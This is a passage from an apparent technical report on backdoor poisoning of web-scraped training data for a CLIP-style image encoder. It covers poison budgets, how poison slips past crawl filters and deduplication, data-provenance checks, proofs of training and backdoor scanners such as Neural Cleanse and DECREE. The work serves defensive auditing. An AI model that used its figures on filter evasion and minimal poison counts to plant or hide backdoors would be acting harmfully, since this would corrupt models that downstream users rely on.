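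Carlini and Terzis also varied the size of the dataset while keeping the number of planted images fixed. To save computing time, they measured how similar the encoder's outputs were for two pictures with the patch, instead of counting wrong answers. Three hundred planted images worked equally well in datasets of 50,000 to 3 million. Seventy-five worked as well up to about a million but less well at 2 and 3 million. The number an attack needs may therefore rise slowly as datasets grow. The company's encoder was trained on more than 100 times as many pictures as the largest dataset in this test contained.

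A sticker on a road sign appears at a different place in each photograph, which makes the backdoor harder to teach with very few poisoned images. When Carlini and Terzis put the patch at random positions in 75 training images, the encoder learned almost nothing about it. With more than about 300 images, random positions worked better than a fixed corner. They also found that a backdoor could work in zero-shot classification but fail when they trained a classification layer on top of the encoder, which is the method the road-sign company used. The number of poisoned images that is enough in zero-shot tests may therefore be too low for the company's classifier.

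*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* gives newer figures for more kinds of trigger. The researchers could still download 2.3 million of CC3M's pairs, so 0.01% was about 230 pairs and 0.1% about 2,300. They trained encoders of two common designs, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. For triggers other than the patch, they searched coarsely for the lowest rate that gave a high success rate. These are some of the results:

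| Attack | Share poisoned | Attack success, ResNet-50 | Attack success, ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.01% (ResNet-50), 0.1% (ViT-B-16) | 100% | 99.8% |
| Small patch, captions left unchanged | 0.07% | 95.0% | 19.0% |
| Photo filter | 0.1% | 78.7% | 41.4% |
| Slight warping of the image | 0.1% | 83.8% | 12.2% |
| Second picture blended in | 0.1% | 75.9% | 95.8% |
| One target image, no trigger | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

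For most triggers, even 2,300 poisoned pairs did not produce a reliable backdoor in ViT-B-16. The encoders were also weak, with zero-shot accuracy of about 15 to 17% on ImageNet, because they had learned from so few images. Carlini and Terzis found larger models easier to backdoor, so backdooring a better encoder may take fewer poisoned pairs than the table suggests.

An attacker who can change only captions may not find enough suitable ones. According to *ToxicTextCLIP*, a collection of a million captions contained fewer than 30 suitable ones for more than half of ImageNet's classes. The researchers used a program to write additional captions, and their attacks on single images succeeded up to 95.8% of the time.

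The split-view experiment on LAION-400M is the most useful result at the scale of the company's encoder. Replacing 1,000 pictures per target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, changed the model's answer for six of ten targets. The experiment didn't establish whether fewer replacements would have been enough, and it tested attacks on single images, not attacks that use a trigger.

### Losses on the way into the training set

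A poison budget counts the items that reach training, and an attacker may have to plant many more. If the attack needs k items in training and each planted item has probability p of reaching it, the attacker has to plant about k/p.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated p for comments on web pages. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies many training sets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments with poison in their own copies of the pages. The poison survived the extraction of plain text 71.9% of the time. Of those pages, 5.5% passed the format, language and quality filters used to build Dolma 3, a public training set. Multiplying the three figures gives p = 0.13%.

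At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training set. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and consider it feasible with automated posting. The 190,000 includes pages without comments, which an attacker could skip. If every site with comments accepted the post and the crawler came back afterwards, about 6,300 comments would be enough. But the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens, roughly 30 times as much text. 250 short comments may therefore not have the same effect as 250 of those documents.

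Further processing can remove some kinds of poison. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues did this, the gibberish attack disappeared, but about two-thirds of planted claims survived. Later training also reduced the effect of such claims. In one model with 1.3 billion parameters, 0.1% of the training tokens were poison favoring one company over a competitor. That model preferred the favored company in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After both models were fine-tuned on clean conversations, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%.

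Other material passes filters much more easily. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use against web crawlers. One tool, Poison Fountain, serves plausible text and code with deliberate errors. Although 66.5% of its code samples had defects, 93.6% of them passed a public filter for training code, compared with 95.0% of real code. Another tool traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Only 16.4% of its output passed public filters, but adding a period to the end of each paragraph raised this to 91.9%. The filters checked a document's form but not its accuracy, and because they are public, an attacker could adapt the poison to pass them.

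These survival rates are for text and code. For pictures, Carlini and Terzis point out that adding faint noise to copies of an image gets them past software that removes exact duplicates. A picture swapped in after the maintainers built the index also avoids any filtering they did then, though the laboratory may filter again after downloading. Unless the company knows what filtering the laboratory did, it should not reduce its poison budget to allow for cleaning.

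### Propaganda, decoys and an accidental backdoor

Some planted material has already reached real crawls. Zhang and colleagues found that Common Crawl contained 564 documents from three addresses running anti-AI tools, and that FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset, contained one page from a crawler trap. Artists also alter their pictures to interfere with AI training. Nightshade, a tool that does this to deter scraping, was downloaded 250,000 times within five days of its release. Fewer than 100 of its images can corrupt an image generator's response to a chosen prompt, but other researchers have found that simple processing such as upscaling weakens this kind of protection.

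State propaganda is present in larger amounts. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found that Common Crawl held 37 English-language articles from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network of websites in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny share of the archive, which adds roughly 2 billion pages in each crawl.

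The investigators also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base by giving it the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it could continue the text. They could not test it for Pravda articles, because most of them appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so the fact that a page is in the archive doesn't show that a model learned it.

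DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". That fairly describes the propaganda in the data, but the investigation doesn't demonstrate a backdoor, because its test measured memorization and involved no trigger. Propaganda can bias a model's answers without a trigger, but it isn't obvious how it could make an image encoder confuse road signs.

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* describes an apparent backdoor in real image data that seems to have arisen without an attacker. CC3M contains 798 very similar pictures with the identical caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon", about 0.03% of the dataset. The researchers used an optimization method to recover a trigger pattern from their own encoder and another from a public encoder trained on a larger related dataset. Adding these patterns to ordinary pictures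 gave attack success rates of 92.4% on their own encoder and 98.9% on the public one. These rates alone don't prove there is a backdoor, because an optimized patch can sometimes fool a model that has none. The repeated pictures and caption make a backdoor a more convincing explanation, and they suggest that fewer than a thousand pairs in a real scraped dataset can create one by accident.

### How much the lack of known attacks proves

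Testers have good reason to treat deliberate backdoors in web data as mostly a laboratory result. In the experiments on image encoders, researchers poisoned their own copies of the data. The search for purchased domains in LAION-400M and CC3M found no attack. Zhang and colleagues identified 3,312 actions against AI in online communities devoted to arguing about it, and even there only 4.6% involved data poisoning. A serious attacker can often find an easier method than waiting a year or more for an unknown laboratory to train on a picture.

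The lack of known cases is good evidence only if someone would have noticed an attack. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within one point of clean models on standard benchmarks, so those scores would not have alerted anyone. Researchers noticed the birthday-cake pictures only because they were ranking CC3M's images by how unusual each one was. Outsiders cannot do such searches when laboratories keep their training data private.

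The likelihood of an attack doesn't help to set the budget, which describes the size of the attack the company wants to be prepared for. Any particular encoder from a reputable laboratory probably has no deliberate backdoor, and this may justify spending less on testing, but it is a poor reason to assume that an attacker would plant only a handful of pictures.

### Three budgets for the road-sign encoder

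The company could use these three budgets. The last column gives the chance that a random sample of 10,000 training pairs, if the laboratory let the company draw one, would contain at least one poisoned pair.

| Budget | Poisoned pairs | Share of 400 million | Chance of at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 2.5% |
| Middle | 40,000 | 0.01% | 63% |
| High | 400,000 | 0.1% | More than 99.9% |

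The low budget matches the number of pictures per target in the LAION-400M experiment and is more than three times the 300 images that were enough for a backdoor in much smaller datasets. This evidence is strong enough that the company shouldn't dismiss the possibility that 1,000 pairs would create a reliable sticker backdoor among 400 million, although no experiment described above shows that they would.

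The middle budget, 0.01%, is a sensible default. In 2023, 60 dollars a year would have bought enough lapsed domains to plant that many pictures, and a small patch worked at the same rate in the experiments on CC3M. If the laboratory's cleaning had removed nine in ten of the planted pictures, 4,000 would still have reached training, four times the low budget.

The high budget uses the 0.1% rate that most of the subtler triggers needed in those experiments. It would suit an attacker with more money, or a company that thinks the number of pairs needed may grow with the dataset. None of the experiments measured how many pairs it takes to make an encoder misread a whole group of ordinary pictures, such as speed-limit signs in snow, so the high budget is the safer choice for that attack too.

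The company should keep all three budgets in its plan, because which budget is hardest depends on the method. Searching for poisoned pairs is hardest at the low budget, where the search must find one pair in 400,000. A mathematical guarantee is hardest to give at the high budget, because a proof that covers 1,000 poisoned pairs may not hold for 400,000.

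## Checking where the pretraining data came from

The road-sign company's ability to trace its encoder's data depends on what the laboratory shares. The laboratory may open the full training set to an auditor, publish only an index of web addresses, answer questions about the data, or release nothing except the model file. Only the full training set allows a direct search for planted pictures, but it contains 400 million pictures, too many for anyone to look at them all.

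### Inspecting a random sample

If an attacker planted a share p of the pairs and an inspector looks at n pairs drawn at random, the chance of seeing at least one planted pair is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The chance reaches 95% when n is about 3/p. The table applies this formula to the encoder's three poison budgets and to a text dataset of a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned.

| Poisoned items | Share | Items to inspect for a 95% chance | Time at five seconds each |
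|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 of 400 million | 0.1% | 3,000 | 4 hours |
| 40,000 of 400 million | 0.01% | 30,000 | 42 hours |
| 1,000 of 400 million | 0.00025% | 1.2 million | 1,700 hours |
| 250 of 1 billion | 0.000025% | 12 million | 17,000 hours |

One person could do the inspection for the middle budget in about a week, but the low budget would take most of a year. These figures also assume that the inspector recognizes poison on sight. That is plausible for a stop sign captioned "speed limit 30", but some attacks alter a picture only slightly and keep its correct label. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of such poisons. If an inspector recognizes only 14% of the poisoned pairs, the 30,000 in the table rises to about 214,000.

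If the inspector finds nothing in 30,000 pairs, the company can be 95% confident that less than 0.01% of the dataset is recognizably poisoned. That could still be almost 40,000 planted pairs, forty times the low budget.

Sampling the pairs where an attack on road signs would probably be makes more sense. An attacker who wants the encoder to represent stickered signs as speed-limit signs will probably use captions about speed limits. If 50,000 captions mention speed limits and 1,000 of those pairs are poisoned, a random sample of 150 pairs from this group has a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned pair. Covering all 40 classes this way takes 6,000 pairs instead of 1.2 million, if the groups are of similar size. A caption search can miss other languages and unusual wording, so this method supplements a sample of the whole dataset.

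The company should draw the sample itself, after the laboratory has fixed the list of pairs, because a sample chosen by the laboratory would be weak evidence about the other pairs.

### Detectors of poisoned training items

Software can flag pictures that an inspector would miss. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, compared nine detectors of backdoor poison on three small labeled image datasets, using twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of the others. Each cell gives the average true positive rate (the share of poisoned items flagged) followed by the average false positive rate (the share of clean items flagged), in percent.

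| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Clean reference pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.7 / 2.0 | 99.9 / 0.4 | 99.8 / 0.2 | 30 per class |
| SPECTRE | 86.0 / 3.1 | 65.6 / 0.6 | 66.1 / 0.3 | None |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.2 / 5.0 | 68.8 / 5.1 | 77.8 / 5.0 | 30 per class |
| Beatrix | 81.2 / 3.9 | 37.4 / 3.7 | 53.7 / 10.6 | 30 per class |
| Confusion Training | 80.3 / 2.8 | 62.0 / 1.3 | 87.0 / 1.2 | 30 per class |
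| PSBD | 74.1 / 19.9 | 54.8 / 2.5 | 53.0 / 4.1 | 30 per class |
| AGPD | 71.2 / 4.1 | 43.3 / 0.2 | 63.9 / 15.8 | 30 per class |
| FLARE | 41.3 / 10.3 | 52.7 / 1.1 | 33.3 / 0.3 | None |
| SCAn | 40.0 / 0.0 | 65.9 / 0.0 | 65.7 / 0.0 | 30 per class |

Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned items, which a real auditor would not have. The averages also obscure how much the older detectors' results vary between attacks. On CIFAR-100, Confusion Training found at least 77% of the poison in six attacks and none in the other three.

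SCR, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, begins by training a classifier on the suspect data. The classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers. SCR subtracts from this list the closest weighted average of the lists for clean reference pictures in the same class, leaving a remainder that the clean pictures don't account for. A single large remainder is weak evidence of poisoning, since clean pictures can be unusual too, but a backdoor tends to push many remainders in the same direction. SCR therefore looks for a class whose remainders share an exceptionally strong shift, and flags the pictures in that class whose remainders point furthest that way. When the researchers left out the step that singles out a class, the false positive rate rose to between 47% and 63%. With that step, SCR flagged nothing in the unpoisoned versions of the three collections.

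SCR needs the whole dataset, control over training and verified clean pictures, and it assumes that the attack has a single target class. The poison rates in the comparison ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and even the lowest was 400 times the share in the company's low budget. Scraped pairs also have captions instead of class labels. The company could not run SCR on the pretraining data without changing the method. It could run SCR on its own labeled photographs, for which it would need 1,200 verified pictures.

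False positives matter a great deal at web scale. A future detector that matched SCR's Tiny ImageNet rates on 400 million pairs would flag about 920,000 clean pairs, and at the low budget only about one in 900 flagged pairs would be poisoned. A laboratory could delete every flagged pair and lose 0.23% of its data. An auditor who wants to know whether the dataset contains any poison could inspect a random sample of the flagged pairs. About 2,800 would be enough for a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned pair, whereas a random sample from the full dataset would need 1.2 million.

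Targeted poisoning requires other methods. SAGE, which Han and colleagues developed, compares each training picture with a small set of verified examples, some clean and some known to be poisoned. In CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned pictures (96%) in every test without a trigger. It discarded less than 2% of the training data, including at most about 1% of the clean pictures. However, an auditor would have difficulty finding the first few poisoned examples and won't have any to start with if the encoder has no known attack.

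The reference set also has to be free of poisoned data. Han and colleagues cite tests of five defenses that rely on a clean reference set, in which poisoning less than 1% of the set was enough to make them fail. The company can protect itself by taking the reference photographs with its own cameras.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tried to detect poisoning without clean references. They studied an attack that changes only labels. Flipping 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 made a classifier assign 99.7% of triggered images from one class to the attacker's class. Their check counts how many of an image's 20 nearest neighbors have a different label. For labels flipped between dogs and cats, its ROC-AUC (the chance of ranking a random poisoned item above a random clean one) was only 0.546 when a model trained on the poisoned labels was used to find the neighbors.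 It was 0.967 with a public encoder not trained on those labels.

A better ranking didn't always make the retrained classifier safer. On the same pair of classes, one method had a higher ROC-AUC than Dey and Islam's preferred audit, but the attack succeeded 2.6 times as often after retraining. The methods also removed different amounts of clean data. Against an attack that made the classifier label trucks as deer, SPECTRE deleted 20% of every class, while Dey and Islam's audit deleted 6% and gave higher accuracy and lower attack success. On three pairs of more similar classes, about a quarter of the attack remained after the audit.

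The same idea could expose the mismatches between scraped pictures and their captions that a split-view attack produces. But the second encoder would need different training data from the first, because encoders trained on the same scraped pairs may have learned the same backdoor.

### Hashes and domain records

Often the laboratory names a public index of image addresses but doesn't share the pictures it downloaded. The company can visit the addresses, but the pictures it receives today may differ from those the laboratory received in 2022.

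Hashes would have helped if the laboratory had used them. When an index includes a cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, for every picture, the downloader can hash each downloaded file and discard any that don't match. Someone who buys a lapsed domain cannot, in practice, make a different picture with the same hash.

Any change to a file alters its hash, so a hash check also rejects harmless edits. Websites often resize pictures, crop them or save them in another format. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of CC3M with a fresh download in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched. A hash check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same when a picture changes slightly, would keep many of these. COYO-700M provides them, but an attacker can design a poisoned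 picture to match one.

A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since the hash was computed. A picture that an attacker put on the page before the maintainer indexed it will pass every later check. Nobody saved the original picture files of LAION-400M, so its hashes were presumably computed from a later download, which could already include pictures from resold domains.

An auditor should also ask what the hashes cover. One version of LAION-5B, a larger successor, came with hashes of the addresses and captions, which do not protect the pictures. A published hash is also useless if nobody checks it. Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each of two older face datasets with hashes, and for each dataset they found only one script that checked the hashes.

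Domain registration records offer some evidence even without hashes. They show when a domain last changed hands, and the company should look for sales between the creation of the index and the laboratory's download. A later sale can't have affected this encoder, though it may hide an earlier sale if the record shows only the latest date. Suspicious domains also need a second check, because in CC3M exact hashes and registration dates together flagged two domains whose owners had merely let the registration lapse and re-encoded their pictures.

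In 2022, expired domains held 0.71% of LAION-400M's pictures, or about 2.9 million. If 3 million of the encoder's pictures came from domains sold in the critical period, and these included all 1,000 poisoned pairs of the low budget, a random sample of 9,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned pair. The inspector would need the laboratory's own copies, because a domain's new owner may have put a harmless picture back. This search also misses attackers who owned their pages from the start or broke into someone else's.

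### Inventories and third-party queries

Developers can describe their data in a software bill of materials, an inventory of a system's components. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) lists minimum elements for AI inventories. These include a hash of the model file, the earlier models the model was built from, and each dataset's hash and provenance, such as its sources, collection methods and cleaning. *TAIBOM* (2025) proposes passing statements about the integrity of components from the dataset through training to use, so that the company's inventory could build on the laboratory's. It provides a software toolkit for this.

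The G7 list is voluntary, and authors following it enter "unknown" for some items they cannot supply, such as the hash of a model file they don't have. It also describes the dataset hash as a hash of the dataset file. For a scraped dataset, that file may be only the index, and a correct hash of the index would not verify the pictures. The working group itself says an inventory is not sufficient for security.

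An outsider can check some of these statements without seeing the data. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tried this with OpenMined, which develops software for analyzing private data. The outside evaluator wrote a query and tested it on mock data with the same structure as the real dataset. EleutherAI then reviewed the query, ran it on the private documents and returned only a summary.

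The trial used a simple keyword method to search more than 200,000 documents for three harmless or fairly mild biological agents, which stood in for dangerous ones. It flagged about 60 documents. For the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, 79% of the flagged documents were relevant, and the search found 79% of the relevant documents. These figures were 21% and 57% for influenza, and 11% and 60% for the respiratory virus RSV. EleutherAI advises evaluators to measure a query's performance beforehand, because this is difficult to do on data they cannot see.

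The road-sign company could send the laboratory similar queries. One could count the pictures from domains that changed owners before the download. Another could search for hundreds of near-identical pictures with the same caption, like the birthday cakes in CC3M. A third could draw the random sample of captions that mention speed limits. The trial left for later work the problem of proving that the query ran as written and on the promised data. Without that proof, a dishonest laboratory could run the query on a cleaned copy.

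### Proving which data trained a model

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the problem of a developer who lies about the training data. In its scheme, the developer gives a trusted verifier a transcript of the training run, containing the data, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The verifier then applies several tests.

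The developer has to derive the random seed for training from the data itself:

s = H(H(d_1) ∘ H(d_2) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand)

Here H is a hash function, d_1 to d_a are the training items, ∘ joins the hashes, and s_rand is a number the developer picks. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the items. Changing one bit of one item produces a completely different order, so a developer can't easily start from the finished weights and construct a harmless dataset that would have led to them.

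Another test relies on memorization. For item d and weights W, the verifier computes

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out items − loss on d,

where loss measures the model's error. M usually jumps at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on d. If the jump is missing for many items, the checkpoint probably didn't come from training on them. The verifier can also retrain the model between two suspicious checkpoints and see whether the weights end up close to the reported ones. With 1% of the items sampled, the tests of seed and memorization cost about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. Retraining costs extra.

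On a language model with 124 million parameters, these tests exposed invented checkpoints and transcripts that combined two training runs. The researchers also secretly added 5% of other data to one stretch of training. The memorization test did not detect the addition, because a verifier cannot test undisclosed items. But the weights had changed by an unusual amount during that stretch, and retraining confirmed the discrepancy.

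A thousand pairs among 400 million are far harder to notice than an extra 5%. Choi and colleagues say their method does not handle small additions and cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. It could also miss small direct changes to the weights. The experiments covered only language models, and the memorization test may need adjusting for image models, which often train on the same data many times. The laboratory must derive the seed before training starts, so it is too late to do this for the company's encoder.

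Later work tries to provide stronger proof or to avoid revealing the data. A zero-knowledge proof of training would convince an outsider that a particular dataset and procedure produced a model, while keeping the data and weights secret. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines such a proof for XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees, which are far simpler than an image encoder. *ZKPROV* (2025) is for language models and proves that a model is linked to an approved dataset, but not that every step of training was correct. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), researchers are only beginning to formalize and prototype proofs of training. The survey describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first commits to the data and weights. Auditors can later request calculations on them, each with a proof that it ran correctly. ZkAudit would solve the problem that EleutherAI's trial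 left open.

Secure hardware is closer to practical use. It isolates a computation from the rest of the machine and signs a record of what ran. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) combined a secure Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100, a chip for training AI models. Their system hashes training items as the program reads them, in any order, and signs a statement that links the dataset to the resulting model. It added less than 11% to the time common operations took on the same secure hardware. Their work does not cover physical attacks on the hardware or side channels, which leak secrets through such things as timing. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that most widely available secure hardware protects only the main processor, where training a large model is often impractical.

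All these methods are meant to stop a developer from lying about the data. They do much less about a poisoned picture that an honest laboratory downloaded unknowingly. Even a perfect proof would only confirm that the encoder learned from the declared 400 million pairs, including the planted ones, so someone would still have to search those pairs for poison.

### Signed model files

If the laboratory releases only the model file, the company can at least check who published it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes the procedure. The publisher computes a hash of each of the model's files, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it with a private key. The user verifies the signature, recomputes the hashes from the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

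NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows one of them, Meta's Llama 3.1, but the signature is no evidence about the data Meta trained it on. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so tampering between training and signing would go unnoticed. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends an additional signature as soon as training ends.

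A signed file can also include claims about the training data or test scores. Each claim is only as reliable as its signer, and the coalition's remedy for a false one is to trust that signer less. Signed claims are therefore useful for assigning responsibility after an incident. The road-sign company should ask the laboratory to sign a statement of which index it used, when it downloaded the pictures and whether it checked hashes.

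### Three grades for inherited data

An auditor can summarize this evidence with one of three grades for how well the company knows the data. The test plan should state what each grade means for approval.

| Grade | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Verified | An independent party had access to the exact files used in training. Hashes or secure storage show that they have not changed since collection. The independent party searched them for poison, with a stated chance of detection at a stated budget. Retraining, secure hardware or a proof of training links them to the model file, and a signature or hash shows that the company has that same file. |
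| Partly verified | The developer has named the dataset and the download date in a signed statement. Someone other than the developer has checked part of the account, for example through domain records, hash comparisons or queries, and has recorded how much of the data the check covered. |
| Unverifiable | The company has only the model file, or statements about the data that nobody outside the laboratory has checked. A valid signature on the file does not raise the grade. |

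Data graded "verified" may still contain poison. A random sample of 30,000 pairs could support this grade at the middle budget but not at the low one, so the auditor should always report the budget with the grade. The auditor should also state which kinds of poison the inspector or detector could recognize.

The road-sign company's encoder is currently graded unverifiable because the laboratory downloaded the pictures without a hash check and nobody outside it has examined them. A signed statement and a check of the domain records would raise the grade to partly verified. For a higher grade, the laboratory would have to let an auditor examine its stored pictures and show that the encoder was trained on them, most likely by retraining it under supervision.

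## Scanning a pretrained model for backdoors

The road-sign company can't inspect its encoder's training pictures, but it can run a backdoor scan, which checks whether a trained model seems to contain a backdoor. Most scans use either weight analysis, which looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the model's weights, or trigger inversion, which searches for a small change to the input that forces one output. Both methods look for triggers, so neither is meant to find targeted poisoning, such as an attack on speed-limit signs in snow.

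### Weight analysis

Much of the evidence about scans comes from TrojAI, a program that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes several versions of weight analysis. The tester starts with models known to be clean or backdoored and computes simple statistics for each layer, such as the smallest, largest and average weight. The tester may also arrange the layer's weights as a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. The tester then trains an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones using these numbers. To scan a new model, the tester computes the same statistics and gives them to this classifier.

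One of the TrojAI teams found a simple example of the traces a backdoor can leave. The last layer of an image classifier has a row of weights for each class. For a trigger to push any picture into the target class, that class has to respond to a much wider range of features than the others, so positive weights accumulate in its row. The team added up each row and tested whether one total was an outlier. This check wouldn't work on the company's encoder, which has no classes. The classification layer the company added has 40 rows, but the company trained them on its own photographs.

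Statistics on whole layers are more general and worked well on small models. One team's weight analysis reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on malware detectors and simple game-playing agents, but only 0.75 on object detectors, which are larger. When Reese and colleagues held the dataset and trigger type fixed, detection got worse as models grew, probably because a large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes.

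The company's bigger obstacle is collecting models known to be clean or backdoored. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) discusses a related method that needs 2,048 of each, and notes that training one backdoored encoder can take 48 hours. At that rate, training all 4,096 models would take one machine more than 22 years. Fine-tuning copies of a single public encoder takes much less computation, and it makes backdoors easier to find because the tester can compare each copy with the original. The company can't make that comparison because it has no clean original of its encoder.

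### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion needs only the suspect model and some clean pictures. The best-known version, from *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), is based on the observation that a backdoor creates a shortcut. Getting a clean classifier to label an arbitrary picture as a speed-limit sign normally takes a large change to the picture. If the classifier has a backdoor that targets that label, a change no larger than the trigger is enough.

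Neural Cleanse describes a possible trigger with a pattern Δ, which gives a color for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. Applying them to a picture x produces a new picture x′:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where m is 0, the original pixel stays, and where m is 1, the pattern replaces it. For each class y_t, the method then looks for the mask and pattern that minimize

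ℓ(y_t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean pictures. Here f is the classifier, and ℓ is its error if y_t were the right answer, so the first term is small when the pattern pushes pictures into class y_t. The term |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that more than 99% of the pictures ended up in the chosen class. The search itself uses gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the total.

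The road-sign classifier would yield 40 candidate triggers, one for each class. Neural Cleanse then checks whether any of them is unusually small. It takes the median size and calculates how far each size lies from it. The median of these distances is called the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Each class gets an anomaly index:

index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. A class is suspicious if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Suppose the median trigger covers 90 pixels, the MAD is 15, and the trigger for "speed limit 30" covers 12 pixels. Its index is (90 − 12) / 22.2, or about 3.5, so the scan reports a backdoor with that class as its target.

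With a threshold of 2, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one class in a model can be far above 5%. If the sizes for 40 clean classes were independent and followed a bell curve, there would be a 60% chance that at least one fell below the threshold by luck. The results were better in the original experiments, where all six backdoored models had an index above 3 and the matching clean models stayed below 2. In a backdoored model that recognized 43 kinds of German traffic sign, the method recovered the trigger, a white square of 16 pixels, in the right place and at nearly the right size. On a backdoored face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, however, the scan also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor.

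These backdoors were easy to find. The four that Wang and colleagues made used a small square, worked on every class and came from training sets with 10 to 20% of the pictures poisoned. Neural Cleanse looks for one pattern that changes how the model classifies pictures of every class, so it may miss a trigger that an attacker has trained to work only on stop signs. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that such methods also miss triggers that change a picture's overall style, because these triggers have no fixed pattern of pixels. Their method, FeatureRE, searches the model's internal features as well, and Reese and colleagues report that it identified models correctly 93% of the time.

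Computing time can also be a problem. Neural Cleanse took about 15 seconds per class on the face-recognition model, so 40 classes would take about ten minutes on a model of that size. For object detectors, where a trigger may affect any of many boxes in a picture, several older scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes. The scanner ODSCAN met the limit by concentrating on the boxes and pairs of classes that looked most promising after a few steps.

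### Scanning an encoder without classes

Neural Cleanse can scan the company's finished classifier but not the encoder on its own, because it tests each class as a possible backdoor target and an encoder has no classes. Scanning the finished classifier can miss a backdoor in the encoder. Feng and colleagues put a backdoor targeting a picture of the digit "1" into an encoder and built three classifiers on it. Neural Cleanse gave the digit classifier an index of 2.18 and flagged it. It gave a traffic-sign classifier, which had no class for the digit, an index of 1.49 and missed the backdoor. The backdoor might have been harmless in the traffic-sign classifier, but the same encoder could have been used in other products.

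Their method, DECREE, scans the encoder directly. It relies on a backdoored encoder giving nearly the same output for every picture with the trigger. Feng and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A trigger raised the average similarity between random pictures from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored encoder, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean one.

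DECREE therefore searches for the smallest pattern that makes all pictures look alike to the encoder. It starts with a random mask and pattern, applies them to a batch of clean pictures, and computes the average similarity between the encoder's outputs. It then shrinks the mask as far as possible while keeping the average above 0.99. Let a be the mask, with 1 for a fully replaced pixel, in a picture of H × W pixels. The final score is

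PL¹ = |a| / (H × W),

which is the share of the picture that the pattern covers. If the share is below 0.1, DECREE reports a backdoor. There is no outlier test, because the search produces one pattern for the whole encoder instead of one for each class.

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders. It found 330 of the 333 backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 2 of the 111 clean ones. The most relevant test for the company was on CLIP encoders with backdoors that targeted a caption, the kind of attack that Carlini and Terzis introduced. DECREE found 33 of these 36 encoders. It may have missed the other three because a target such as "truck" fits many captions, so pictures with the trigger don't all end up at quite the same point. DECREE also works without the original training data. In one experiment, it separated clean from backdoored encoders using pictures from an unrelated dataset.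 The company could run it on any varied set of photographs that it trusts.

However, a detection rate of 99% is too optimistic for an unknown encoder. Feng and colleagues excluded encoders with weak backdoors. For attacks whose target was a picture, the trigger had to succeed at least 99% of the time on the intended classifier. The CLIP encoders were also fine-tuned copies of a public encoder, so the clean copies probably varied less than encoders from different laboratories would. The researchers say DECREE may fail on triggers that cover the whole picture and on stealthier attacks.

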